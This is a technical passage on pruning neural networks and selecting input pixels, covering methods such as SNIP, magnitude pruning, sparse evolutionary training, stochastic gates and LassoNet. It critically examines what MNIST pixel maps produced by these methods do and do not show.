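Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, used this learning signal to prune a network before training it at all. SNIP stands for single-shot network pruning. It gives every connection a switch, $c_{ji}$, with all the switches on at first, and measures how fast the loss changes as each switch starts to close. The size of that change, divided by the total over all connections, is the connection's score:

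$$s_{ji} = \frac{\left|\partial L/\partial c_{ji}\right|}{\sum_{\text{all connections}} \left|\partial L/\partial c\right|}$$

SNIP can compute every score from one batch of images. It keeps the highest-scoring connections in the whole network, up to a chosen number, and permanently removes the others. Ordinary training then adjusts the remaining weights.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes that the derivative can also be written as the weight times the loss's gradient with respect to that weight. In the first layer, this is again $W_{ji}\,x_i\,\delta_j$. The error signal $\delta_j$ depends on all the later layers, so the size of the starting weights matters. *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2019) warns that if these weights amplify or weaken signals too much, the scores become unreliable across layers, and pruning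 may disconnect a whole layer.

The full LeNet-300-100 network had an error of 1.7% on MNIST. Using SNIP, Lee and colleagues got 1.6% after removing 95% of the parameters and 2.4% after removing 98%. But networks pruned before training generally still do worse than networks that start dense and become sparse, according to Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues in *Sign-In to the Lottery*. They find that knowing the right weight signs would be enough to close the gap, but that methods like SNIP don't find them.

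### Maps that look like digits

To find out which connections SNIP keeps, Lee and colleagues computed SNIP's scores from batches of 100 images, each batch from a single class. They mapped the surviving first-layer connections onto the input pixels. With a batch of 0s, these connections formed a 0. Other batches produced the other digits, and with Fashion-MNIST the maps showed the outlines of the garments. The shapes became clearer as the share of removed connections rose from 10% to 90%.

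Lee and colleagues conclude that the pruned network receives signals "only from the most discriminative part of the input". They see this as clear evidence that SNIP removes connections that are unimportant for the task.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation. Before training, the network gives each label a probability near one tenth, so the errors at its outputs are nearly the same for every image of a 0. The random later weights turn them into a similar error signal at a given hidden unit each time. The average error signal is then well away from zero, and the score is roughly

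$$|W_{ji}| \times |\bar{\delta}_j| \times |\bar{x}_i|$$

The only factor that depends systematically on the pixel is $\bar{x}_i$, the pixel's average value over the batch. The map should therefore look like the average 0, whether or not the bright parts distinguish a 0 from anything else. Labelling all the 0s as 7s would change the error signals, but the map should still look like a 0.

A bright pixel does not necessarily help distinguish one class from another. For example, the most useful pixels for telling a 3 from an 8 are in the gaps on the left side of the 3, where an 8 has ink. But a map made from a batch of 3s shows the strokes of the 3, including those on the right that the two digits share.

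### Inverting the image

If the score follows pixel values, then reversing black and white should change the map. Take an image of four pixels with values 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.5, and let every weight be 0.1 and the error signal be 0.3. (In a real network, the error signal would also change with the image.) The scores, before dividing by the total, are as follows:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
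|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Inverted value | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.015 |

If SNIP keeps two connections, it keeps those from pixels 3 and 4 for the original image and those from pixels 1 and 2 for the inverted image. The two images contain the same information, but the second mask keeps the background and cuts the brightest part of the original drawing.

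Lee and colleagues also tried inverted images and got the same maps. The formula predicts this result too if the inputs were centred, meaning that the average brightness was subtracted first, so the result does not clearly support their interpretation. The original values above have a mean of 0.325 and become −0.325, −0.325, 0.475 and 0.175. The inverted values have a mean of 0.675 and become the same four numbers with opposite signs. Since the score does not depend on the sign, both images give 0.010, 0.010, 0.014 and 0.005.

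In a full network, the two versions give identical maps on average over random starts, although their error signals could differ for a particular set of starting weights. Flipping the signs of all the inputs and all the first-layer weights leaves every hidden unit's input unchanged, so every error signal and every score also stays the same. Positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, so averaging over random starts removes any difference between the maps.

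Lee and colleagues do not say how they scaled their inputs. They probably centred them in some way, because coding the background as 0 and ink as 1 would almost certainly have produced reversed maps for single-class batches. The score therefore follows the distance between a pixel's value and zero, rather than brightness as such, and whoever prepares the data decides where zero is. In the centred example, the grey fourth pixel has the lowest score, below the two blank ones, because it is closest to the average.

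Lee and colleagues also ranked connections by the gradient alone, without multiplying by the weight. The maps were less consistent and sometimes differed between original and inverted images, which is harder to explain. A ranking that took account of the gradient's sign would produce such differences, because the gradient changes sign when the inputs do, but a ranking by size alone should still follow the pixel values.

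### Batches with all the digits

Lee and colleagues also varied the batch size, using images from all ten classes and removing 90% of the connections. With a single image, an 8, the surviving connections traced that 8. As the batch grew, their pattern approached the average of all the training images, and the pruned network's error fell.

The map from one image matches the formula. Larger batches are more complicated because SNIP adds the signals from all the images before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative signals can cancel. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 in both of two images, another has the value 1 in the first image and 0 in the second, and both weights are 0.1. If the error signals for the two images are 0.3 and −0.3, the constant pixel scores 0 and the other scores 0.03. If both error signals are 0.3, the constant pixel scores 0.06 and the other still scores 0.03.

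A constant pixel's score, like a bias's, depends on whether the errors are mostly in one direction. Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Pruning at Initialization*, give the score for a simple linear model trained on absolute errors, where each image contributes only the sign of its error. In that model, a constant pixel's score is proportional to the difference between the number of predictions that are too high and the number that are too low.

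Before training, the output error for each label is about −0.9 on images with that label and 0.1 on the others, so the errors should nearly cancel in a batch with equal numbers of all ten digits. The average error signal at a hidden unit is then also close to zero, at least if the later layers behave roughly linearly. In that case, the gradient for a first-layer weight comes mostly from the covariance between the pixel's brightness and the error signal, which is large for pixels whose average brightness differs between classes.

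Lee and colleagues are partly right about mixed batches, because SNIP does tend to favour pixels that help to separate the classes. But their main evidence comes from single-class batches, where the score involves no comparison between classes. The resemblance to the average training image does not show whether SNIP favours pixels with more ink on average or pixels that differ between digits, because on MNIST both are concentrated in the middle. Adding the same bright mark to every image would distinguish the two explanations, since the mark would stand out in the average image but score close to zero in a balanced batch.

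A map that looks like a digit also doesn't show that the selection of pixels is what makes the pruned network accurate. Bar and Giryes computed SNIP masks from pure random noise and then trained the pruned networks on real images. They used VGG-19, a large convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The test accuracies were:

| Connections kept | SNIP on random noise | Random mask | Largest starting weights |
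|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.5% | 89.2% | 92.2% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 86.3% | 91.3% |

The masks made from noise were better than random ones, even though the noise contained no objects. Keeping the largest starting weights, which requires no images, worked slightly better. A convolutional network has no pixel map, so these results do not test the digit maps directly. In LeNet-300-100, such noise would give all pixels the same expected score, so the map would be roughly flat.

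## Masks left by pruning and rewiring trained networks

SNIP scores connections before training, while magnitude pruning cuts the connections with the smallest weights after training. Han and colleagues used magnitude pruning to make their banded mask of LeNet-300-100. Other researchers have since used it, along with methods that keep rewiring a sparse network as it trains, to rank pixels and see which pixels a hidden unit combines.

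### Cutting the smallest weights

Han and colleagues prune a network in four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. In each layer, multiply the standard deviation of the weights by a chosen number to get a threshold, and set every weight smaller than the threshold to zero, ignoring signs.
3. Train the surviving weights further, starting from their current values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to prune more.

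If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.04 and the chosen multiplier is 1.5, the threshold is 0.06. Pruning then keeps a weight of −0.09 and removes a weight of 0.05.

The extra training in step 3 lets the remaining weights make up for the lost ones. On AlexNet, a large network for photographs, Han and colleagues could remove half the weights without losing accuracy even if they skipped this step. With it, they could remove four fifths in one round and about eight ninths over several rounds.

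Han and colleagues pruned LeNet-300-100 from 267,000 parameters to 22,000. The error fell from 1.64% to 1.59%, a difference of five test images. The first layer kept 8% of its weights, or 24 of 300 connections for an average pixel. Pixels near the centre of the image kept more connections than those at the edges. They say that pruning detected "visual attention regions", and that the central weights are important because people write digits in the centre.

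Edge weights could be small simply because a blank pixel coded as zero gives its weights no learning signal. They stay at their random starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. Han and colleagues did use weight decay, but the pruning threshold alone would probably have removed these weights. Suppose all the starting weights lie between $-a$ and $a$, and training pushes more than 8% of the layer's weights outside this range. Keeping only the largest 8% in magnitude then removes every weight that never moved. At this pruning rate, a connection may be missing only because its weight did not grow.

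Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, reports a similar map for a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Alvarez removed the smallest 78% of the weights, then averaged the sizes of each pixel's first-layer weights and found the lowest averages in the corners of the image. Alvarez concludes that the corners do not inform the network's predictions. The paper mainly contributes a statistical test for choosing how much to prune while keeping the error below a chosen limit with a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee covers the pruned network's predictions and does not explain why the corner weights are small. One would also expect the blank pixels to be in the corners, so the map adds little to what the data alone would show.

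Han, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mining the Knowledge of Weights for Optimizing Neural Network Structures*, trained a second network that takes the weights of a 784-300-100 network as input and outputs a multiplier for each pixel, where zero removes the pixel. It kept 456 of the 784 pixels, and accuracy was 98.41%, compared with 98.36% for the original network. The mask did not fully follow the ink, because it removed pixels at the top and bottom edges but kept the left and right edges. The paper leaves the reason for future work.

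The second network's design may explain this. It is a convolutional network that treats the weight matrix as an image, with the pixels in flattened order. In that order, the top and bottom margins are long unbroken runs, while the side margins are gaps of about eight pixels between one row's ink and the next. A network that pools neighbouring entries could easily blur over such short gaps, so the map may partly reflect the network that made it.

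### Rewiring a sparse network as it trains

Mocanu and colleagues introduced sparse evolutionary training (SET) in 2018, which avoids training a full network. The network starts with a small number of randomly placed connections. After each pass through the training data, SET removes a fixed share of the connections in each layer, those with weights closest to zero, and adds the same number of new ones at random. Over time, pixels whose weights grow accumulate more connections.

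Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, used SET to rank pixels. Their method, QuickSelection, gives each pixel a strength, the sum of the sizes of its surviving weights:

$$s_i = \sum_j |W_{ji}|$$

A pixel with three connections of size 0.4 has a strength of 1.2, so it ranks above a pixel with twelve connections of size 0.05, which has a strength of 0.6.

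Counting the pixels that have live connections would not show which pixels a SET network uses. On MNIST, the network has 1,000 hidden units and about 23,000 first-layer connections, 3% of the possible number. SET replaces a fifth of these connections after each training pass, so each pixel gets about six new ones on average. Immediately after rewiring, nearly every pixel therefore has a live connection, including the blank ones.

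At the start of training, the pixel strengths form a random pattern. After ten passes, the central pixels are the strongest, and the map resembles the area where digits have ink. QuickSelection trains a denoising autoencoder, which receives an image with random noise added and learns to output the clean image, so a pixel becomes strong if it helps to rebuild the image. Training never uses the labels, so the central pattern cannot come from choosing pixels that distinguish one digit from another. The added noise also favours weakening the blank pixels, since their connections bring only noise into the hidden units.

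Atashgahi and colleagues tested the ranking by training a separate classifier, built from decision trees, on the 50 strongest pixels. It got 93.8% of test digits right when QuickSelection had trained for 10 passes, 93.5% after 100 passes, and 94.2% with the best settings. A rival autoencoder that learns which pixels to select reached 95.4%. Fifty pixels therefore give fairly good accuracy, but less than the roughly 98% that networks reach with all 784.

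The same strength score worked badly in a fully connected autoencoder. The 50 pixels it ranked strongest gave an average accuracy of 68.8%, with a standard deviation of 28.7 points over five runs. Each pixel's strength there is a sum of 1,000 weights. Many of these may still be close to their random starting values, which would hide the differences between pixels.

MNIST has no list of which pixels are useful, so Atashgahi and colleagues also tested QuickSelection on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 20 informative features and 480 that are pure noise. Removing features from weakest to strongest raised a classifier's accuracy until 480 were gone, while removing just the 20 strongest reduced accuracy to chance. Strength can therefore be used to find informative features without labels, at least when those features are related to one another, as in Madelon. Fifteen of the 20 are combinations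 of the other five, so the informative features help an autoencoder reconstruct one another, while the noise features do not.

Atashgahi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks*, developed a successor called NeuroFS, which trains on the labels and removes whole pixels. After each pass it drops the weakest pixels and brings back a smaller number of dropped ones, choosing those whose missing connections have the largest gradients. A blank pixel coded as zero has a gradient of zero, so it is last in line to return. The table gives the average accuracy of a separate classifier on sets of 25 to 200 selected pixels:

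| Pixels used | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by NeuroFS | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| Selected by QuickSelection, adapted to use labels | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| All 784 | 97.9% | 88.3% |

When NeuroFS selects 50 pixels from MNIST, most of the pixels it removes are towards the edges. Its settings require it to end with about 206 active pixels, from which it picks the strongest 50, so the number it removes is not evidence about the digits. Across five runs with different random starts, the first-layer connections became fairly similar while those in later layers stayed very different. This fits Koster and colleagues' finding that independently trained masks tend to drop the same pixels.

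Strength also ignores everything after the first layer, so a pixel can rank high even if its weights lead only to hidden units with no outgoing connections. In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose ranking pixels by sensitivity, which is how much each output changes when the pixel changes slightly, averaged over images and summed over classes. A pixel connected only to such units scores zero. With this ranking, a network trained with SET selected better features than a fully connected one on 11 of 18 datasets.

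### Which pixels go together

A ranking or pixel map gives one number per pixel, but a connection mask also shows which pixels feed the same hidden unit. For example, a network with four hidden units and one output might take an image of 2 by 2 pixels, with pixels 1 and 2 in the top row and pixels 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The row mask connects each hidden unit to the pixels in one row, while the column mask connects each unit to the pixels in one column.

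| Hidden unit | Row mask | Column mask |
|---|---|---|
| A | pixels 1 and 2 | pixels 1 and 3 |
| B | pixels 1 and 2 | pixels 1 and 3 |
| C | pixels 3 and 4 | pixels 2 and 4 |
| D | pixels 3 and 4 | pixels 2 and 4 |
| Connections left per pixel | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

The pixel maps are identical, but the networks can compute different functions. Suppose the network should answer "yes" when exactly one of pixels 1 and 2 has ink, and "no" otherwise. With the row mask, unit A can compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and unit B can compute $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Their sum is 1 when the answer should be "yes" and 0 when it should be "no", so the network can always answer correctly.

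With the column mask, no weights will work. When pixels 3 and 4 are blank, the output score is a function of pixel 1 plus a function of pixel 2, $f(x_1) + g(x_2)$. The scores for the two "yes" images add up to $f(1) + g(0) + f(0) + g(1)$, and the scores for the two "no" images add up to the same total. Both "yes" scores would have to be above the cutoff and both "no" scores at or below it, which is impossible when the totals are equal.

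In a real network, a pixel can keep 24 of its 300 connections in about $10^{35}$ ways, all of which give the same value on the map.

### Small patches in photographs

Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, looked at the masks of individual hidden units. They used ImageNet32, which contains almost 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network has 3,072 inputs. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and is fully connected, so its design doesn't indicate which pixels are neighbours.

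The network was pruned by iterative magnitude pruning, which repeats the lottery ticket procedure over many rounds. Each round removes the smallest 30% of the remaining weights in each layer and resets the others to their values after 1,000 training steps. After 13 rounds, about 1% of the weights were left, and accuracy had risen from under 9% for the full network to over 12%. Both figures are low for this dataset, but guessing would give 0.1%.

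At this point a first-layer unit has 31 inputs left on average. Some units keep far more, and removing those units lowered accuracy much faster than removing the units with the fewest inputs. To check whether a unit's inputs are close together, Pellegrini and Biroli recorded the offset between every pair of pixels that feed the same unit. For example, a unit that reads three adjacent pixels in a row has two pairs one step apart and one pair two steps apart. Short offsets were much more common than in a randomly pruned network.

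The units with the most connections mostly take input from small patches of the image, often shaped like horizontal, vertical or slanting lines. In many of them, positive and negative weights alternate across the line, so the unit responds to an edge between light and dark. Convolutional networks learn similar filters, but their designers set the small patches in advance. Units with about 20 connections have no clear shapes.

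Counting live pixels would show almost none of this patch structure. With 1% of the weights left, an average input still has about ten connections, so most inputs are probably live, and adding up all the patches would blur them together. The overall distribution of connections also differs from MNIST's, and pruning does not empty the margins of these photographs. Pellegrini and Biroli found more connections near both the centre and the edges, where they note that these images tend to have structure.

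They also tested whether the patches depend on the labels. Using the same images, they merged the 1,000 categories into ten groups, once by meaning (dogs or devices, for example) and once arbitrarily. With meaningful groups, accuracy reached over 36%, pruning improved it, and the patches appeared. With arbitrary groups, accuracy was at most 13%, pruning did not help, and the masks looked like those from random pruning.

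The images did not change, so these masks cannot simply record where the images vary. But with arbitrary groups the network mostly memorised its training images, and its weights may have been too noisy for any pattern to survive pruning, so the experiment does not show that the patches contain the pixels that best separate dogs from devices. The patches also disappeared, along with the benefit of pruning, as Pellegrini and Biroli cut the training set towards 2% of its size.

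### Why repeated pruning might produce patches

Magnitude pruning looks only at the sizes of weights, so it is not obvious why it should favour neighbouring pixels. Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, propose a feedback loop. ("Local receptive field" is the usual name for a small patch that a unit reads.)

Their explanation concerns a unit's input before the function $\phi$, which they call its preactivation, $\lambda$. If a unit adds up many pixels from all over the image with random weights, its preactivations across many images roughly follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. A unit that detects an edge in a small patch behaves differently. It is near zero for most images and far from zero for a few. Kurtosis measures this difference:

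$$\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\lambda - \bar\lambda)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and $\bar\lambda$ is the mean preactivation. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A unit that gives 0 for 90% of images, 1 for 5% and −1 for 5% has a kurtosis of 0.1/0.1² = 10. Redman and colleagues suggest that each round of pruning makes the preactivations less Gaussian, that this favours more local weights in the next round of training, and that pruning these makes the preactivations less Gaussian still.

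In one of three tests on ImageNet32, Pellegrini and Biroli replaced the photographs with Gaussian images that have the same average brightness at each pixel and the same correlations between pairs of pixels, but no sharp edges. After ten rounds of pruning, the masks had no obvious structure and were much less local than those from real photographs. One explanation is that pairwise correlations between neighbouring pixels are not enough to produce the patches. Another is that the artificial images may be harder to classify, since Pellegrini and Biroli also saw the patches vanish when the network could not learn its task. Comparing networks with equal accuracy on the two datasets would help separate these explanations.

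Redman and colleagues also measured kurtosis during pruning. It rose almost steadily with iterative pruning, rose less when they did all the pruning in one step, and did not rise significantly with random pruning. Iterative pruning also gave the most local masks, and it surpassed the other methods in kurtosis before it surpassed them in locality, as the feedback loop would predict.

The third test looked at individual weights. For each one, Redman and colleagues calculated how much the unit's kurtosis would change if they removed only that weight. When the kurtosis is above 3, the "cavity score" is

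$$\frac{\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda \text{ without the weight}) - \mathrm{kurt}(\lambda)}{\mathrm{kurt}(\lambda)}$$

If removing a weight raises the kurtosis from 5 to 5.1, the score is 0.02. A positive score means that removal makes the unit less Gaussian. The weights were then grouped by the round in which pruning eventually removed them. The average score of the weights removed in round 8, for instance, was negative until seven rounds were over and turned positive just before their removal. The groups removed in other rounds followed the same pattern.

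This match is striking because magnitude pruning never calculates kurtosis. Redman and colleagues take it as strong support for their hypothesis that pruning increases kurtosis as much as possible, but it shows only that the removed weights had positive scores on average. Other choices might have raised kurtosis more, and they acknowledge that checking every choice is infeasible. The result also doesn't establish that kurtosis causes the patches. Pruning by cavity score instead of by size would be a more direct test, and they suggest using the score to design new pruning methods.

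### Weight size depends on the scale of the input

Magnitude pruning and strength are both based on the assumption that larger weights matter more. But if one pixel's values become ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, the network's outputs stay the same while the pixel's strength falls by a factor of ten. Changing the scale of every pixel from 0 to 1 to 0 to 255 would not affect the pixels' ranking. However, a method that applies one threshold to the whole network could then prune more of the first layer, because its weights would need to be 255 times smaller to produce the same outputs.

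Scaling each pixel separately can change the map. For QuickSelection, Atashgahi and colleagues standardised each pixel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while for NeuroFS they used min-max scaling. The difference affects how strongly a weight is trained. If a black-and-white pixel has ink in a fraction $f$ of images, and a unit's error signal averages zero overall but is higher by $d$ on those images than on the others, the learning signal for the weight connecting them, ignoring its sign, is $f(1-f)d$ on the 0-to-1 scale and $\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,d$ after standardising.

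| | Ink in half of images | Ink in 1% of images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal, 0-to-1 scale | 0.25*d* | 0.0099*d* | 25 |
| Learning signal, standardised | 0.5*d* | 0.0995*d* | 5 |

The weight from the rare pixel therefore initially grows 25 times more slowly on one scale and only five times more slowly on the other. The same digits could give a map with faint edges or much stronger ones, depending on which scale the researcher used.

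In *Neural Network Relief*, Dekhovich, Sluiter and colleagues (2021) score a connection's contribution to its unit by multiplying the size of the weight by the average size of the input. For each unit, they add up the contributions of all its connections and its bias, keep the largest contributors that together make up at least 95% of the total, and cut the rest. Repeating this on LeNet-300-100 left about 1.5% of the parameters, with an error of 1.98%.

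This score stays the same if a pixel's values are scaled up and its weights are scaled down to match, but like SNIP's score, it depends on which brightness is coded as zero. A blank pixel coded as −0.42 scores 0.42 times the size of the weight, even though its value never changes. Using the standard deviation of the pixel's values instead of their average size would also remove this dependence. But every blank pixel would then score zero, and the map would show it as unused no matter what weights the network had learned.

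## One gate per pixel

Han, Koster and their colleagues wanted small networks or random weights that work, and their pixel maps were by-products. Other researchers have designed methods to choose inputs, often because inputs such as protein measurements are expensive to collect. MNIST is one of the standard tests for these methods. Most of them give each pixel one gate, train the gates together with the network's weights, and add a penalty for every gate that stays open.

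### Putting a price on pixels

With gates $g_1$ to $g_{784}$, the objective is

$$\min_{W,\,g}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x^{(n)}\odot g;\,W),\,y^{(n)}\big)+\lambda\,\#\{i: g_i\neq 0\}$$

The first part is the average prediction loss over $N$ images $x^{(n)}$ with labels $y^{(n)}$. The second part adds $\lambda$ for each open gate. Keeping a pixel lowers the total if it reduces the average loss by more than $\lambda$ when the other kept pixels are already there. A pixel that is always zero never does this, and neither does an exact copy of a kept pixel. The number of pixels kept depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

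Checking every subset is impossible, since 784 pixels have about $10^{236}$ subsets. Gradient descent can't minimise the count directly either, because a slight change in an open gate leaves the count the same. An obvious substitute is the L1 penalty $\lambda\sum_i |g_i|$, which grows with the size of each gate. In a linear model, an L1 penalty on the weights gives the lasso, a standard statistical method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

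Each gate multiplies the weights behind it, so training can shrink a gate and enlarge its weights to compensate. A gate of 0.01 followed by a weight of 20 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 0.2, but the penalty is 100 times smaller. Training can shrink all 784 gates this way without dropping any pixels. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) note in *SAND* that the first-layer weights would absorb their gates if the gates did not also add noise.

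Penalising the weights as well closes this loophole. Pixel $i$'s gate and weights affect the predictions only through the 300 products $g_i W_{ji}$. Let $v_i$ be the list of these products and $\|v_i\|$ its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the penalty is $\lambda(g_i^2 + \|W_i\|^2)$, where $W_i$ is the list of the pixel's 300 weights, then for a given $v_i$ the penalty is smallest when the gate's size equals the length of $W_i$, and that smallest value is $2\lambda\|v_i\|$. For $\|v_i\| = 4$, a gate of 2 and weights of length 2 give a penalty of $8\lambda$, while a gate of 1 and weights of length 4 give $17\lambda$.

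The gate is therefore unnecessary, and one can penalise the length of the pixel's weights directly. This is the group lasso:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{784}\|W_i\|,\qquad \|W_i\|=\sqrt{\sum_j W_{ji}^2}$$

A suitable training step shortens each pixel's weight vector by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that. Suppose a pixel has two nonzero weights, 0.03 and 0.04, so the vector's length is 0.05. A step of 0.01 shrinks both weights by a fifth, while a step of 0.06 sets both to zero and removes the pixel. An ordinary lasso on the individual weights would work less well because it does not specifically push all of an input's connections to zero together, as Dinh and Ho (2020) explain in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*.

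A similar loophole remains between the first and second layers. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, halving every first-layer weight and bias and doubling every second-layer weight changes no prediction but halves the group lasso penalty. The later weights therefore need their own penalty or upper limit.

*Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) attaches several gates to each pixel and penalises the squares of all the factors. With $D$ factors, counting the weights as one, the calculation above gives a penalty proportional to $\|v_i\|^{2/D}$. Two factors give the group lasso, where shrinking a pixel's weights from length 1 to 0.01 makes the penalty 100 times smaller. With four factors, the penalty grows with the square root of the length, so the same shrinkage makes it only 10 times smaller. Weak pixels therefore keep a relatively large penalty until their weights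 reach zero.

### Gates that open at random

Random gates also prevent weights from making up for small gates. If a gate is 0 for one batch of images and 0.6 for the next, no fixed weight can compensate for both.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, use what they call hard-concrete gates. Each gate has one learned number, $\log\alpha_i$. For every batch, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

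$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha_i}{2/3}\Big),\qquad g_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\;1.2\,s-0.1)\big)$$

The second formula slightly stretches the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1 and then clips the result, so any $s$ below 1/12 closes the gate completely and any $s$ above 11/12 opens it fully. The probability that the gate is at least partly open is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha_i+1.6)$. Gradient descent can reduce this probability because it changes smoothly with $\log\alpha_i$, so the sum of these probabilities replaces the count of open gates.

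After training, the method replaces the random $s$ with $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\log\alpha_i)$. A gate then stays shut if $\log\alpha_i$ is below about −2.4. At that value, the gate was open in 31% of the training draws, so the final network can exclude a pixel that it sometimes received during training.

Louizos and colleagues put gates on the pixels and hidden units of LeNet-300-100. The network kept 219 pixels and had an error of 1.4%. They multiply the penalty on each gate by the number of weights it controls, so the penalty is 300 times the base value for a pixel and 100 times for a unit in the first hidden layer. Doubling the width of the first hidden layer would double the penalty on every pixel, even though the digits would be the same.

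With a separate penalty strength for each layer, the network kept 266 pixels and had an error of 1.8%. Louizos and colleagues list three other compression methods that had the same error on the same network but kept 278, 311 and 512 pixels. The digits and the network's accuracy therefore don't determine how many pixels a method keeps.

### One stochastic gate by hand

Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues found that hard-concrete gates choose quite different pixels from one run to the next. They blame the logistic noise in the formula, which produces extreme values too often. In *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), they replace it with Gaussian noise:

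$$g_i=\max\big(0,\min(1,\;\mu_i+\varepsilon_i)\big),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Training adjusts $\mu_i$, which starts at 0.5, while $\sigma$ stays at 0.5. The gate is open with probability $\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities.

At the start, the gate is open with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If the first draw of noise is 0.2, the gate is 0.7, and a pixel value of 1.5 enters the first layer as 1.05. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, opening the gate further raises the penalty at a rate of 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048. If it would also reduce the loss at a rate of 0.03, the penalty outweighs that reduction by 0.018, and with a learning rate of 0.1, $\mu_i$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4982. If the loss had fallen at a rate of 0.08 instead, $\mu_i$ would have risen to about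 0.5032.

The pull of the penalty depends on where $\mu_i$ is:

| $\mu_i$ | Chance that the gate is open | Pull of the penalty, as a multiple of $\lambda$ | Gate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 0.48 | 0 |

The penalty pulls a gate towards zero more strongly as $\mu_i$ approaches zero and only weakly once $\mu_i$ reaches 1, so gates tend to end up fully open or fully shut. For a blank pixel coded as zero, any penalty coefficient above zero closes the gate, just as weight decay removes such a pixel from a connection mask.

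The noise also allows closed gates to reopen. Without it, a gate that reaches zero gets no gradient from the loss and stays closed. The noise occasionally opens the gate, so training can raise it again if the input is useful. In one simulated regression, a useful input's gate closed early and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

To compare the two kinds of gate, Yamada and colleagues trained networks to tell 3s from 8s, with the penalty set so that about six pixels remained. Over 20 runs, accuracy averaged 92.4% with stochastic gates and 91.7% with hard-concrete gates, both far above the 50% or so expected from guessing. The stochastic gates selected much more consistent pixels from run to run, and the number of pixels varied less.

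The user still has to search for a penalty strength that gives the desired number of pixels. When the classes are hard to separate, training until every gate settles can overfit, so Yamada and colleagues recommend stopping early and applying a cutoff such as 0.5 to the gates. They acknowledge that tree-based classifiers sometimes do slightly better, although these need retraining on the selected inputs.

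Stochastic gates are still used. *GRAFT* (Ashhad, Hoehndorf and Henao, 2026) uses them to choose inputs for predicting survival times, and *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data* (Naor and Lindenbaum, 2025) computes a separate set of gates for each sample.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, give each pixel a direct connection to the output, alongside its connections to the hidden units. For a single output, the network computes $\theta^\top x+f_W(x)$, where $\theta_i$ is the weight of pixel $i$'s direct connection and $f_W$ is an ordinary network. Training minimises

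$$L(\theta,W)+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |W_{ji}|\le M\,|\theta_i|\ \text{ for every hidden unit } j$$

The constraint blocks the first loophole, because the first-layer weights can't grow while $\theta_i$ shrinks. With the default $M=10$ and $\theta_i=0.02$, none of the pixel's first-layer weights can be larger than 0.2. When $\theta_i$ reaches zero, they must all be zero too, so the pixel no longer affects the network's output.

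LassoNet first trains on all 784 pixels. It then raises $\lambda$ in small steps, continuing from the previous network each time, until no pixels are left. The user gets the whole series of networks for little more computation than training one takes. Starting with few pixels and adding more gave worse results.

The penalty shrinks the weights of the pixels it keeps, too, so Lemhadri and colleagues train a new network on those pixels before measuring accuracy. The constraint can also be awkward when a pixel matters only in combination with another. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two pixels has ink, a direct connection from either pixel does not help. But the hidden units can use a pixel only if its direct connection is nonzero, and the penalty discourages that.

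Lemhadri and colleagues also trained LassoNet to tell 5s from 6s. In a network that used 220 pixels, they set each pixel in turn to full ink and measured how much the predicted probability of a 6 rose. The pixels at the lower left had the largest effect, which makes sense because a 6 has a stroke there that closes its loop, where a 5 usually has a gap. This test is better evidence of which pixels distinguish the two digits than a map that merely avoids the margins, because it measures how much the prediction changes with each pixel.

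### Selecting a fixed number of pixels

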